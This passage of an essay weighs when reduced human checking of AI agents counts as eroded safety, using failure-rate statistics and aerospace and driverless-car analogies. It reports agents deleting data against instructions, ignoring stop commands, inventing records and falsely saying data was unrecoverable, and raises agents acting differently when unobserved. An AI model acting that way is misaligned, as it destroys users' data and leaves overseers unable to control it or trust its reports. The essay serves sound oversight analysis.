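Many agents ask for confirmation before they run a command or access a sensitive system, and many vendors warn users to check important results. The confirmation prompts could serve as a standard because they are specific and in place before the user forms any habits. The warnings are too general to breach because they don't specify how much checking is enough.

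One weakness of these prompts as a standard is that the user can often switch them off in the settings, and the vendor can change the default in its next update. The vendor allows users to turn off a prompt, so doing so is hard to call deviant. The safety policies that AI companies write for themselves have the same weakness, because the companies can revise them.

A default setting becomes a standard when someone other than its user adopts it as a rule. If a company requires any agent working on its payment code to ask before every command, a programmer who switches off the prompts breaks that rule, and anyone can ask who approved the exception. Even without such a rule, the prompt is some evidence that the vendor thought the action risky enough to interrupt the user, so a user who turns it off should have some reason to think otherwise.

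### What the task allows

The limits an operator sets for one task most resemble NASA's design expectation. They are stated before the agent starts and can be as specific as the operator likes. In a case Huang retells from Fortune, an investor building a prototype with Replit's coding agent wrote his main constraints in capital letters. On the ninth day the agent deleted the records of 1,206 executives, created four thousand fake user records, and wrongly told him he could not recover the data.

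In a second case Huang describes, a researcher at Meta told an agent called OpenClaw to suggest which emails to archive or delete and to take no action until she agreed. The agent's memory system lost that instruction, and the agent began deleting messages in bulk. She sent several stop commands from her phone, but they had no effect, and she had to end the process by hand.

Both agents clearly exceeded their limits, but neither operator had relaxed a limit. These failures of control would become part of a normalization of deviance only if people saw smaller oversteps first and got used to them. The cases also show that stating a limit clearly in an instruction doesn't enforce it. An agent with read-only access could not have deleted anything, whatever happened to its memory. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), a voluntary guide that the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA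 published in October, calls this kind of breach a "control incident". It defines the term as significant uninstructed actions that compromise explicit or implicit limits an operator has imposed.

Often, though, nobody states any limits, which leaves out what Jacovi, Miller and their co-authors call a contract, meaning the behaviour that a person expects of a model. In their definition, a person trusts a model with respect to a contract if the person believes the model can maintain it and accepts being vulnerable to what the model does. The model is trustworthy with respect to that contract if it really can maintain it. The trust is warranted if that capability causes it, so that changing the capability would change the trust.

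Without C, these definitions can't be applied. Suppose a manager asks an agent to "tidy up the customer database", and the agent deletes 300 accounts that nobody has used for five years. One colleague thinks tidying includes this, and another is horrified. Neither is wrong, because the manager never settled whether the task included deletion. Nobody can call the result a clean run or an anomaly, so it can't count for or against giving the agent more freedom.

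*Trust in AI* (2022) turns the same idea into a calculation. Given a model and a contract, the evaluator estimates the likelihood that the model will succeed on the contract, using evidence about its behaviour:

score = P(the model succeeds on C | the evidence)

The evaluator then uses the scores for many contracts, along with an analysis of the risks and consequences, to choose a level of human involvement, from close oversight to full independence. If an operator reduces checks on a task without stating the contract, the probability doesn't refer to any defined event. Stating a contract doesn't make the score high. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* notes that a person can believe an AI system will keep to its contract for reasons unrelated to how trustworthy it is.

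Google DeepMind has proposed that nobody should assign a task unless a program can verify its outcome. Huang draws a harsher conclusion from this, that someone who can't formally specify the expected outcome hasn't defined a task but "granted a license". By that test, most open-ended use of agents grants a license. The test is too strict, because someone who asks for a friendlier version of a letter can't specify friendliness formally but can read the result and reject it. Jacovi and his co-authors also allow for implicit contracts, so an operator doesn't have to write down that the agent mustn't delete the company's only backup. An unspecified task has some limits that everyone would recognize and many others that people would disagree about. Agents with more freedom face these disputed limits more often, because they make more of the choices.

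### How closely to read a routine change

Software engineering has no standard rule for how closely a person should read an AI agent's routine code changes. Some teams require a second person to approve every change, but that requirement alone doesn't specify how closely the person must read it.

Willison (2025) suspected in October that a key skill in working with coding agents was an intuition for when a change doesn't need close review, an idea he found "deeply uncomfortable". Seven months later he was leaving some production code unread, and by the end of August he described the skill as confidently instructing agents and then confidently verifying that they had made the right changes.

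He did have something like a prior standard. He had long held that "vibe coding", in which the programmer doesn't look at the code at all, was fine for personal tools but grossly irresponsible in software for other people. He now says his own work has drifted closer to it. He still applies his knowledge of security, maintenance and performance, so he hasn't broken the standard as he first set it. But he set it himself and can change it without asking anyone, which makes it weak, however sincerely he holds it.

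For a team with no such line, reading less is a change of habit, and the habit may have suited conditions that have since changed. Willison observes that the whole software development process assumed a programmer needs a day to write a few hundred lines. At that pace, a team could read every line in little time. At two thousand lines a day, reading every line takes up much of the working week, and the team has to ask what it was gaining from the habit.

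Treating every departure from habit as deviance would also count improvements as deviance, such as reading code twice as closely or replacing half the reading with automated tests that catch more bugs. The critic objects only to changes that reduce safety, and so needs evidence about safety, which the habit itself can't provide.

An unwritten rule can still be a standard. If colleagues criticized a programmer last year for merging unread code, the team had such a rule. A habit also carries more weight when others rely on it, for example if the company has told a customer that a person reads every change. If agents' changes start causing failures that reading the code used to prevent, and the team explains each one away, it is accepting signs of danger, which is the core of Vaughan's concept. Even if that doesn't happen, a team that reads less may still be guilty of erosion, because erosion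 depends on evidence and doesn't require a rule.

### Common practice as the measure

Barkett and colleagues argue that the problem is the lack of a mature standard. In an established industry, they write, people build up safety norms over decades, often after accidents. In AI, "with no mature standard to measure against, industry practice becomes the baseline", and practices that would count as deviant under a mature standard become the standard.

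This is plausible as a description of how people behave. A manager who wonders whether to let agents merge code will ask what other companies do, and official standards are still being developed. In May 2026, slides from NCCoE (2026), the cybersecurity centre of the US standards agency NIST, listed security controls for AI agents as work in progress, which more than 500 responses to a public request for information would help shape. But Barkett and colleagues cite only two classic papers for the claim, both on how technologies such as the QWERTY keyboard become locked in. Those papers explain why an early choice can last, but they provide no evidence about what AI companies compare themselves with.

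Common practice isn't the proper measure of what people ought to do, and Barkett and colleagues don't claim it is. If it were, an industry could never be at fault as long as its members were all careless in the same way. In the 1932 *T. J. Hooper* case, an American appeals court held tugboat owners liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive the weather forecast, even though most tugs didn't carry them. The court treated custom as evidence of reasonable care, but not as conclusive.

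Common practice can also conflict with caution. The security company StrongDM excludes reading code from its way of working, so a programmer there who read a code change would be departing from the local norm.

The argument also has a weakness when used to call a practice deviant, because nobody has written the "mature standard" and anyone who applies it has to guess what it will require. That guess is fairly safe for prompt injection, where the older security rule already applies, but much less safe for routine code, where a mature standard might require strong tests and a quick way to undo a release without requiring anyone to read the code line by line.

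### Growing first and writing the rule later

If there was no standard to breach, the complaint may be that nobody set one before extending the agents' use. That is a different fault from deviance, and sometimes not a fault. Barkett and colleagues cite the dilemma that a technology is easiest to control before people understand its effects, which they do only after wide use. A team that wrote a detailed rule for its agents in the first week would mostly be guessing, because it has to use the agents to some extent to find out which mistakes they make.

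A team can write a provisional rule without knowing how reliable the agent is. In an afternoon, it can list what the agent must not touch and decide who approves exceptions and what result would lead it to reinstate a check. CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, gave interim advice of this kind in guidance released on 1 May with agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK. According to a passage quoted by the company TinyFish, until standards mature, organizations should assume that agents may behave unexpectedly and plan for "resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains". The guidance doesn't bind private companies, but since May they can hardly claim that they had no guidance to follow.

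How serious the omission is depends on what the agent can damage. A team that lets an agent write draft release notes without a rule has done nothing wrong, because somebody can delete a bad draft. But a team that, without stating any limit, starts letting an agent take actions nobody can undo is at fault even if no harm results, because it may learn where the limit should have been only after causing permanent damage.

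Setting a target for AI use makes the omission worse. According to Huang, Amazon told its engineers in 2025 to do at least 80 percent of each week's work with the company's own AI coding tool. Some weeks later, the tool deleted and rebuilt a cloud environment, and a thirteen-hour outage followed. Huang doesn't show that the target caused the outage, and writes only that nobody had authorized the tool to judge that rebuilding a production environment was the right repair. If that is accurate, Amazon had been more precise about how much work its engineers should delegate to the tool than about what the tool was allowed to decide.

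## How much does a run of successes prove?

A team accused of erosion will usually point to its record and say that the agent has done this kind of work hundreds of times and nothing has gone wrong. How much that record proves is partly a matter of arithmetic. Suppose, in the team's favour, that the agent never changes, that its tasks resemble one another, that a failure on one task makes a failure on the next no more likely, and that a programmer checks every result and never misses a fault. Real conditions are less favourable, because vendors update their models, checks miss things, and a system might behave differently when unobserved. A record that proves little under the favourable assumptions therefore proves even less in practice.

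### What 300 clean runs rule out

Say the agent has made 300 changes to the code and all of them were clean runs. Nobody knows its true failure rate, meaning the share of such changes that would do harm if nobody caught them. Call that rate p. Each change then has a chance of 1 − p of being clean, and the chance that n changes in a row are clean is

(1 − p)^n

If p were 5%, a run of 300 clean changes would be about a one-in-five-million event, so nobody should believe that p is 5%. If p were 0.1%, such a run would happen 74% of the time and would surprise no one. Somewhere in between is the highest rate that the record leaves plausible. Statisticians usually draw the line at the rate that would produce such a run only 5% of the time:

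(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p. So n × p ≈ 3, and

p ≈ 3/n

After n runs without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n, a result known as the rule of three. After 300 clean runs, the bound is 1%. Lowering it to 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean runs. A team that merges twenty changes each working day would collect the first 300 in three weeks and all 30,000 in about six years.

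The bound is only an upper limit, so an agent with 300 clean runs may fail far less than 1% of the time, or never. The 95% means that if the agent failed on 1% of changes or more, the team would see 300 clean runs at most one time in twenty. It doesn't mean there is a 95% chance that the failure rate is below 1%. That probability also depends on what the team had reason to believe about the agent before the runs.

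A record of successes still counts after a single failure. With one failure in 300 tasks, the bound rises from 1% to about 1.6%, and it returns to 1% once the team reaches roughly 475 tasks in total with no second failure. A team that keeps count can therefore respond to a mistake without panicking or explaining it away.

### The next 300 tasks

The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace approached the same problem from the other end in the eighteenth century. He asked how confident one can be that the sun will rise tomorrow if all one knows is that it has risen every day so far. His answer assumes that, before the first observation, every success rate from 0 to 100% was equally likely, which statisticians call a uniform prior. After n successes and no failures, the chance that the next attempt succeeds is

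(n + 1)/(n + 2)

For 300 clean runs this is 301/302, so the chance that the next change fails is about 0.33%. That sounds reassuring. But the team wants to drop the check for months of work, and the same assumption also gives the chance that the next m tasks are all clean. After n clean runs, the uniform prior has become a distribution concentrated near perfect reliability, in which a success rate s has density (n + 1) × s^n. Averaging s^m, the chance of m more successes, over that distribution gives

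(n + 1)/(n + m + 1)

With n and m both 300, this is 301/601, or about one half. So after 300 clean runs, the odds are roughly even that the next 300 tasks will include a failure. If the team responds by giving the agent ten times as much work, the chance that the next 3,000 tasks are all clean is only 9%. The team is most likely to repeat the claim that the agent gets 99.7% of changes right, which comes from the same record.

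One can fairly object that the uniform prior treats a failure rate between 50% and 51% as just as likely as one between 0 and 1%. A team that believed this would not let an agent work on its code. A team with other good evidence, such as a vendor's test results on similar work, can start with a more favorable prior. If that evidence is worth another 300 clean runs, the chance that the next 300 tasks are all clean rises from a half to two thirds, which is still too low to plan on.

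### What a check has to earn

Whether a ceiling of 1% is low enough depends on what a failure costs. A check saves money by catching failures before they do damage, so dropping it pays when

failure rate × share of failures the check catches × loss per failure < cost of the check

The share should count only the failures that nothing else would stop. If the automated tests would have caught a bug anyway, reading the code did not prevent that failure.

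Suppose reading one of the agent's changes takes $10 of a programmer's time and catches every failure. On an internal reporting page, a failure costs $500 to clean up. The check breaks even at a failure rate of 2%, since 2% of $500 is $10. After 300 clean runs the ceiling on the failure rate is 1%, so reading a change saves at most about $5, half of what it costs. The team can stop reading these changes, and 150 clean runs would have been enough.

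On the payment code, a failure costs $100,000, so the $10 check breaks even at a failure rate of 1 in 10,000. After 300 clean runs, the ceiling on the failure rate is 1 in 100, a hundred times higher, so the check could be saving the team as much as $1,000 per change. The team needs about 30,000 clean runs before it can drop the check here, even though 300 were enough to drop it in the other case.

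| Loss per failure | Break-even failure rate | Clean runs needed | Cost of checking them at $10 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500 | 2% | 150 | $1,500 |
| $5,000 | 0.2% | 1,500 | $15,000 |
| $100,000 | 0.01% | 30,000 | $300,000 |

The last column is always three times the first, so at this level of confidence a team has to spend about three times as much on checks as it fears losing before it can justify dropping them. A company that merges thousands of changes a day can afford this for quite serious failures, but a team of five usually can't.

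Even if the team used its best estimate of the failure rate instead of the 95% ceiling, it would have far too few runs to justify dropping the check on payments. On Laplace's estimate of 1 in 302, reading a change saves about $1.70 on the reporting page and about $330 on the payment code. Dropping the payment check would take 10,000 clean runs instead of 30,000, and the team has 300. A company that a single failure could bankrupt also has reason to be stricter than the formula, which only compares averages over many tasks.

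The team needs the same number of clean runs before dropping a check even if the check is imperfect. Suppose the programmer catches only half of the agent's failures. The 300 clean results then put a ceiling on the rate of failures that this programmer would catch, and those are the only additional failures that dropping the check would let through. The agent's real failure rate may be twice that ceiling, but the half that the programmer misses was already getting through.

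Under the formula, a team can also have reasons to drop a check that have nothing to do with the agent's record. If the agent starts producing changes ten times as long and reading one costs $100, the break-even rate on the payment code rises to 1 in 1,000, and 3,000 clean runs are enough. A team that reads less because reading has become more expensive may be acting sensibly even though it has learned nothing new about the agent. A team can also reduce the loss from a failure instead of gathering more evidence. If it releases each payment change to a few customers first and can undo it within minutes, a $100,000 failure may become a $500 one. Its 300 clean runs are then plenty, provided that the release process does limit the damage.

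### When failures have to be almost impossible

Aircraft engineers faced an extreme form of this problem long before coding agents existed. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, start from the usual requirement for critical systems on airliners, less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. This is less strict than it sounds, because at that rate a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance over thirty years of at least one such failure in any given critical system, and each aircraft has many.

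Their result applies Laplace's rule to hours instead of tasks. An observer who begins in complete ignorance and watches a program run for some period without failing should give it an even chance of running that long again without failing. To give it an even chance of running for a billion hours without failing, the observer would first have to watch it run that long without failing, which would take about 114,000 years.

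Butler and Finelli reached the same conclusion at NASA in 1993, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They calculated how long it would take to see one failure when testing a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Testing one copy would take about 1.14 million years on average, and testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years.

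Fixing faults as they turn up helps less and less. In one set of test data that Littlewood and Strigini analysed, total testing time was 22 times the program's expected time to its next failure after 40 failures, and 70 times after 130. They think this is because faults that cause frequent failures show up early and get fixed, leaving the ones that testing rarely triggers. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. Each fix can also introduce a new fault, and the only way to be sure that it hasn't is another long run without failures. A team that rewrites its agent's instructions after every mistake should expect the same pattern, with the biggest improvements coming first.

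A team might also hope to multiply failure rates. If the agent fails on 1% of changes and an automated reviewer misses 1% of bad ones, perhaps only 1 in 10,000 changes is a failure that gets through. That holds only if the two fail independently, an assumption both papers reject for separately written programs. The experiments they cite found that two versions of a program often fail on the same inputs, partly because some inputs are harder than others. Multiplying is even less justified when the agent and reviewer run on the same model, as they do at Anthropic. The team would have to measure how often both fail together, which again means counting rare events.

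If testing can't supply the confidence, it has to come from somewhere else, such as knowledge of the design. Littlewood and Strigini show that someone who wants to be able to claim an even chance of a million hours without failure, but can test for only a thousand, must essentially believe that before the test begins. Beliefs that strong have a poor record. In *A Prognostic Launch Vehicle Probability of Failure Assessment Methodology for Conceptual Systems*, Williams, Ross and Nieberding compare risk studies of the space shuttle with the risk calculated after its retirement. Studies done a dozen years after the first launch, well after Challenger, still put the chance of failure many times too low. They left out most human errors, which these engineers consider the main root cause of launch failures.

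None of this sets a fixed limit on what a record can prove. In their 2011 retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini complained that others credited them with hard numerical limits, and wrote that claiming the same limits for all systems "would be absurd". Butler and Finelli also allow an exception for systems that handle inputs rarely but can be tested quickly. A system that handles one input a day, and can be tested in a tenth of a second per input, would need about 16 months of testing instead of a million years.

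Coding agents are closer to that exception than to flight software. A company can run 30,000 coding tasks in parallel on copies of its code, and few of its failures need to be as rare as one in a billion. But Butler and Finelli point out that someone must also decide whether each answer is right, which often takes longer than running the test. Littlewood and Strigini add that as computers make long tests easier to run, the main doubt becomes whether the test set-up and whatever judges the results can be trusted. For a coding agent, running the 30,000 tasks now costs less than judging them, which accounts for the $300,000 in the table above.

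### Miles without a driver

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, apply the equation behind the rule of three to driverless cars, with miles in place of tasks. Human driving in the United States led to 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher, driverless cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a single death. That would take a test fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour, about twelve and a half years.

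That is the best case. If some deaths occur, as they surely would, measuring the death rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet. Crashes and injuries are much more common than deaths, so a few million miles without any would be enough to show that the cars match the human rates. Kalra and Paddock conclude that developers can't use road tests to prove, before release, that their cars cause fewer deaths than human drivers.

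Jones (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post to a mailing list for safety engineers, called the 400-year figure "just silly". He asked why anyone would assume only 100 cars, and calculated that 100,000 cars driving an hour a day would cover the distance in 14 years. His arithmetic is right, and it makes the evidence seem less out of reach. But people would already be using a fleet that large, so it can't provide proof before release. In a message that Jones quotes, Strigini defends the original calculation as a best case. He concedes that cars and roads change, but argues that a claim that fails even if nothing changes is certainly too strong. He also thinks it is more realistic to ask how much the miles add to what engineers already had reason to believe, since nobody develops a car without other precautions.

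When Kalra and Paddock wrote, Google's self-driving cars had covered about 1.3 million miles, nearly always with a person ready to take over. Waymo, which grew out of that project, reports 271.3 million miles with no human driver through June 2026, almost exactly the distance Kalra and Paddock had asked for. Its cars had 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same cities, and 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths, about three instead of about 58. Three is a small count, but its 95% upper bound is just under eight, still less than a seventh of 58.

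These are the company's own comparisons, though it must report its crashes to the federal regulator and publishes the identifiers that let others check them. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group funded by American car insurers, made an independent comparison in July 2026. It reported in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* that the cars had 64 crashes serious enough for a police report in about 50 million driverless miles, a rate 68% below that of human drivers in the same places. The rate was 76% lower in Phoenix and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small.

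The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) gives two reasons for caution about this study. The cars stayed off freeways, where 22% of human drivers' police-reported crashes occur, and they often travel empty, so a collision injures fewer people. Empty seats can lower an injury rate more than a crash rate, so the 68% figure is the more reliable of the institute's results. Quartz (2026) adds that the cars drive only on urban roads the company has already mapped. The study, *Rise of the machines*, limits its results to the driverless vehicles it examined.

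With those limits, this is about as strong a case as anyone has made from a record for relying on an automated system. The company's figures imply about 180 crashes with injuries, so the record is not an unbroken run of successes. It is persuasive because somebody counted the failures and could compare them with a known human rate. Few software teams know how often their own programmers' changes cause harm, so even if they carefully counted an agent's failures, they would have no human rate to compare them with.

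Even this record doesn't settle the question Kalra and Paddock began with. At the national average, human drivers would have killed about three people in 271 million miles. That average is only a rough guide because it includes freeways and motorcycles, but a comparison of deaths alone would rest on very few cases. The company's comparison sensibly combines deaths and serious injuries, so the 95% is mostly about injuries. Most of the evidence that now supports carrying passengers without a driver also came from doing it.

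### The absence of disaster

In general, the absence of disaster is some evidence of safety, though someone who accepts Rehberger's charge against AI companies might go further and deny this. An observation is evidence for a view if it is more likely when the view is true than when it is false, and a safer agent is always more likely to get through a task without a failure.

How much a run of successes favours one estimate of an agent's failure rate over another depends on the estimates being compared. Suppose one programmer thinks the agent fails once in 100 tasks and another thinks once in 10,000. The chance of 300 clean runs is 5% if the first is right and 97% if the second is. The record therefore favours the second estimate by about 20 to 1, which ought to change the first programmer's mind. If a third programmer thinks the agent fails only once in 100,000 tasks, the chance is 99.7%,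 so the record hardly distinguishes the third estimate from the second. Three hundred successes are strong evidence against frequent failures but almost no evidence about rare ones. Since a severe failure is tolerable only if it is rare, such a record does little to show that an agent can be trusted with tasks where failure would be severe.

All 24 shuttle flights before Challenger returned safely. Someone who put the risk of losing a shuttle at 1 in 100 per flight would have given that record a 79% chance, and someone who put it at 1 in 100,000 would have thought it practically certain, so the record should have surprised neither of them. The rule of three is rough for so few flights, but the exact calculation gives a 95% upper bound of nearly 12% per flight. Counting only safe returns also ignored NASA's most useful evidence, the burned O-rings, which could reveal something about the joint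 that the returns could not.

The test pilot Michael Meier describes making the same mistake in *Lessons Learned and Murphy's Corollary* (2015). He tests hang gliders for a manufacturer, and he and his colleagues began landing near the hilltop they had taken off from to save the drive back up from the valley. He made perhaps 1,500 such landings over more than fifteen years. Then, on an approach he thought he had flown perfectly, turbulence caught him just before touchdown and he crashed. He escaped with a sprained ankle and whiplash, and concluded that the decision to land there had been a bad one every time. He argues that people slip into believing that something could not have gone wrong because it didn't.

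To show how success misleads, Meier points out that a choice with a 99% chance of going well has a 17% chance of going wrong at least once in 18 attempts. That is correct, but his landings must have been a good deal safer than 99%, because at that rate the chance of 1,500 successes in a row would be about one in three million. His record still didn't show that they were safe enough to justify risking his life to save a truck ride. The payment code raises the same problem, but with a much smaller possible loss.

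Meier also had better evidence than his successes. He nearly always met turbulence on the way in, had often thought "this may not end well", and had watched other pilots crash and blamed their technique. Many of his 1,500 landings were therefore not clean. Such warnings are usually far more common than disasters, so people can learn about them even when the record is too short to learn anything about the disaster itself. A software team that logs stray edits and near misses can learn something from 300 tasks, whereas one that logs only outages may record nothing for years. If the first team finds no anomalies, it has stronger evidence of safety than a lack of outages would give, but only about the kinds of disaster that give some warning.

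## When does a good record stop being good evidence?

Three hundred clean runs put a ceiling of about 1% on an agent's failure rate, provided that no failures were missed, the coming tasks resemble the past ones, and the agent works the same way when nobody is checking. A team can keep citing the 300 runs after one of these conditions stops holding. Sometimes the record is then just weaker evidence, and simple arithmetic gives the new ceiling. In other cases it is no longer evidence about the failure that worries the team.

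### Trouble that passed for success

The easiest mistake is counting a run as a success because it ended well. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the Presidential Commission's report on the Challenger accident, Feynman accused NASA officials of doing this with the O-rings. Before Challenger's last flight, the officials noted that erosion on a January 1985 flight had reached only a third of a ring's radius. Because a ring in an experiment had failed only when cut a full radius deep, they claimed a safety factor of three.

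Feynman compared the O-ring to a bridge built to stand up under three times its load. If a beam cracks a third of the way through under the ordinary load, the bridge has no safety factor, because no beam was supposed to crack. Nobody understood why some joints eroded more than others, so nobody could rule out erosion three times as deep on the next flight. The formula for predicting erosion was a curve fitted to scattered data, and some measurements were twice what it predicted.

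Working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100, and managers put it as low as 1 in 100,000. Feynman pointed out that a machine with a 1-in-100,000 risk should produce a string of perfect flights, while a much riskier one will show near failures within a reasonable number of trials. The shuttle had already had many near failures, which supported the engineers' estimate.

An organization can also improve its record by changing what it calls a failure. Blades in the fuel pumps of the shuttle's main engines developed cracks. The Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft engines, treats a cracked blade as a failure. NASA came to count only a blade that had broken through, and by that definition no engine had failed. Feynman thought this might be reasonable, since inspectors could replace cracked blades between flights, and three engines had run for long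 periods with a few cracked blades without losing one. But NASA had no proof that cracks always grow slowly enough for a blade to last the flight, which the argument required.

Suppose the software team looks again at its 300 changes and finds that in 12 of them, or 4%, the agent edited something outside its task, always harmlessly. The team judges that perhaps one such edit in fifty would have caused harm, which implies a harm rate of about 1 in 1,250. An agent with that rate would complete 300 tasks without harm nearly four times out of five, so the clean record was little reassurance. The estimate is rough because the "one in fifty" is a judgment, but it is enough to justify keeping the check on the payment code, where the team could accept a failure rate of at most 1 in 10,000.

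Real agents do take harmless steps outside their tasks. *Incident Report* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, describes unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs of a cybersecurity test in July 2026. The institute found no harm from any of them. It had switched off safeguards and allowed internet access for the test, so 10 in 122 is not a failure rate for agents in ordinary use.

To make the record usable again, the team has to define a clean run in writing before it starts counting, then check the old logs against that definition, which works only if the logs are detailed enough. *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*, an opinion piece in Eurasia Review, proposes a short standard record for AI incidents: the agent's assignment and tools, what it did beyond the assignment, the evidence, how people noticed and contained it, any effect on outsiders, and the conditions under which work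 resumed. It also recommends separating what the agent did from guesses about its intent, because an agent's fluent account of its own conduct can't replace the logs.

A recount may still leave an anomaly that nobody can explain. Feynman thought an unexplained departure from the design could always recur in a worse form. With such an anomaly, the team needs to know the cause, or have a limit that would hold whatever the cause, before it can take reassurance from the other 288 runs. Restarting the agent without further trouble isn't enough. Eurasia Review suggests reproducing the original failure, where that is safe, and showing that the new controls withstand a comparable challenge.

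### A different model or a different task

People often keep relying on a record after the design it describes has changed. *The Challenger Accident*, a chapter in a history of NASA's Marshall center, reports that engineers were confident in the shuttle's booster from the start of testing, and suggests that this may have come from the success of the Titan rocket. They scheduled firings of the whole motor before they had finished pressure tests of the joint and case. They also ran fewer tests than were run on liquid-fuelled engines, because testing the large motor cost more. The Titan had succeeded, but with a joint of a different design.

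Williams and colleagues describe the same habit in their review of launch failures. They decided against listing reused hardware as a separate cause because the problem was what people failed to do with it, such as testing it enough or respecting unwritten limits. One of their cases shows how small the difference between what is tested and what flies can be. In 1999 a Titan rocket left a military satellite in a useless orbit because somebody had typed a zero instead of a one into its flight software. Testers had run the software with default values instead of the ones entered for the flight, so their good result didn't apply to the version that flew.

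People also tend to be selective about which past records they apply to a new system. A safety officer counted nearly 2,900 earlier flights of solid-fuel rockets and found 121 failures, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was fairer for mature rockets, with perhaps a little under 1 in 100 for very careful work. NASA's officials objected that those rockets had carried no people. That kind of objection is legitimate, but in the same passage they cited the historical success of crewed flight. A software team does much the same if it dismisses the old model's mistakes because the vendor has released a better one, but still adds the old model's 300 clean runs to the new model's record.

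A long clean record can be weak evidence after an update. Suppose the payment code team has the 30,000 clean runs it needs. It thinks there is a 10% chance that the new version has broken something badly, so that 5% of payment changes now fail, and a 90% chance that the failure rate is unchanged. The expected failure rate is then at least 10% of 5%, or 0.5%, which is fifty times the rate at which the check breaks even. That minimum would be the same if the old record were ten times as long.

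The old record still helps, though, because it means the team needs only about a hundred new checks instead of another 30,000. If the update did break something this badly, the chance of 100 new runs all being clean would be about 0.6%. After seeing them, the team should put the chance of such a breakage below 0.1%, and its contribution to the failure rate falls to about a third of the break-even figure. This works only for large faults. If the update moved the failure rate from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 2,000, a hundred runs would almost certainly turn up no failures, and the payment check would again be worth doing.

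The team can gather fresh evidence with little effort by having the new version repeat old tasks whose right answers are already known. If its results match on 294 of 300, a programmer has to read only the other six. The test fails if the new model learned from the team's published code, since it may then reproduce the approved answers without being able to solve the next problem. The team can also ask the vendor to keep the old version available, so it can choose when to switch and start the count again.

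Change can also make a record overstate the current risk. The shuttle's main engines had about 16 serious failures in 250,000 seconds of running, 13 in the first half and three in the second, because engineers kept fixing the faults they found. The average over the whole period therefore overstated the failure rate of the later engines. Feynman guessed there would be one more surprise in the next 250,000 seconds, or 1 in 500 per engine per mission, but warned that some repairs might have missed the true cause. Even with this record, other estimates ranged from 1 in 300 by engineers at Marshall to 1 in 10,000 by the manufacturer's engineers and 1 in 100,000 by NASA's management.

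A record on short tasks is weaker evidence about long ones, even when the agent stays the same. Say the 300 clean changes took the agent ten steps each. If every step carries the same small risk of failure, 3,000 clean steps put the ceiling on that risk at about 0.1% per step. For a task of 200 steps, the ceiling on the risk of at least one failure is then about 18%. The true risk could be lower, because an agent with more steps has more chances to notice and repair its own mistakes, or higher, because a long task may need planning that the short ones didn't. The team could find out only by testing the agent on long tasks.

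Greater capability is a reason for particular care. AISI had judged open internet access an acceptable risk when it tested earlier models, and concedes that it did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as the models improved. A more capable agent usually makes fewer of the old mistakes, which is what people look for in a trial. But it can also do things its predecessors could not, and the old record provides no evidence about how it will use those new abilities.

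### When people read fewer of the changes

So far the team has read every change. Suppose it starts reading only one in ten, and another 300 changes go through without trouble. The team has confirmed that only about 30 of them are clean. By the rule of three, 30 clean runs bound the failure rate at about 10%, where 300 would have bounded it at 1%, so an equally long record without trouble is now only a tenth as strong as evidence.

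The old evidence still counts after the team starts to sample. If the agent and its tasks haven't changed, the team can add the 30 new clean runs to the first 300, and the ceiling on the failure rate is still just under 1%. But sampling slows the team down when it has to replace evidence that no longer applies. If the vendor swaps the model on the day sampling begins, only the 30 new runs are relevant, and the team needs 3,000 changes in total to get back to 300. At twenty changes a day, that takes thirty weeks instead of three.

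Reviewers also discover problems later when they read only a sample of the changes. In the table below, the agent makes twenty changes a day, an update raises its failure rate to 2%, and reviewers recognize every bad change they read.

| Share of changes read | Clean runs in 300 quiet changes | Ceiling on the failure rate | Average time until someone reads a bad change | Bad changes released unread by then |
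|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 300 | 1% | 2.5 working days | 0 |
| 1 in 10 | 30 | about 10% | 5 weeks | 9 |
| 1 in 100 | 3 | 63% | 50 weeks | 99 |
| None | 0 | none | never | no limit |

The last column doesn't depend on the failure rate, because a team that reads one change in ten will, on average, release nine bad changes for each bad one it reads. At $500 each, that may be an acceptable loss for the reporting page, but for the payment code the nine cost $900,000 before anybody notices.

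The table is too harsh in one respect, because some faults come to light without anyone reading the change. If the website goes down, the team will hear about it. Suppose a fifth of the faults in unread changes come to light this way, and the team reads one change in ten. It then has a 28% chance of learning about any given fault, made up of 10% from reading and a fifth of the remaining 90%. Its 300 changes with no known faults count as about 84 clean runs, and the ceiling is around 3.6%. Automated tests also help, but only with the faults they can detect. Running them on every change gives the team a full record for those faults and none for the rest. A security hole can go unnoticed for years, so some of the worst faults are among the most likely to be missing from the record.

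If an agent's output grows tenfold and the team keeps reading as many changes as before, it gathers clean runs at the old rate. A drop in the share of changes that a person reads, to a tenth of what it was, isn't enough to call this erosion. The exposure has still grown, because a failure rate of up to 1% allows up to three bad changes in 300 and up to thirty in 3,000.

This arithmetic works only if the sample is random. Programmers who pick the changes that look risky will learn about those changes, and if the agent chooses which of its work gets reviewed, the team learns nothing about the rest. The team can also test its readers by planting twenty known faults among the changes and counting how many they find. If they find twelve, their 30 clean runs count as about 18, and the ceiling on the agent's failure rate rises from about 10% to nearly 17%. Above all, the team should report its record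 as the number of changes that a person or a tool checked.

### Good behaviour under observation

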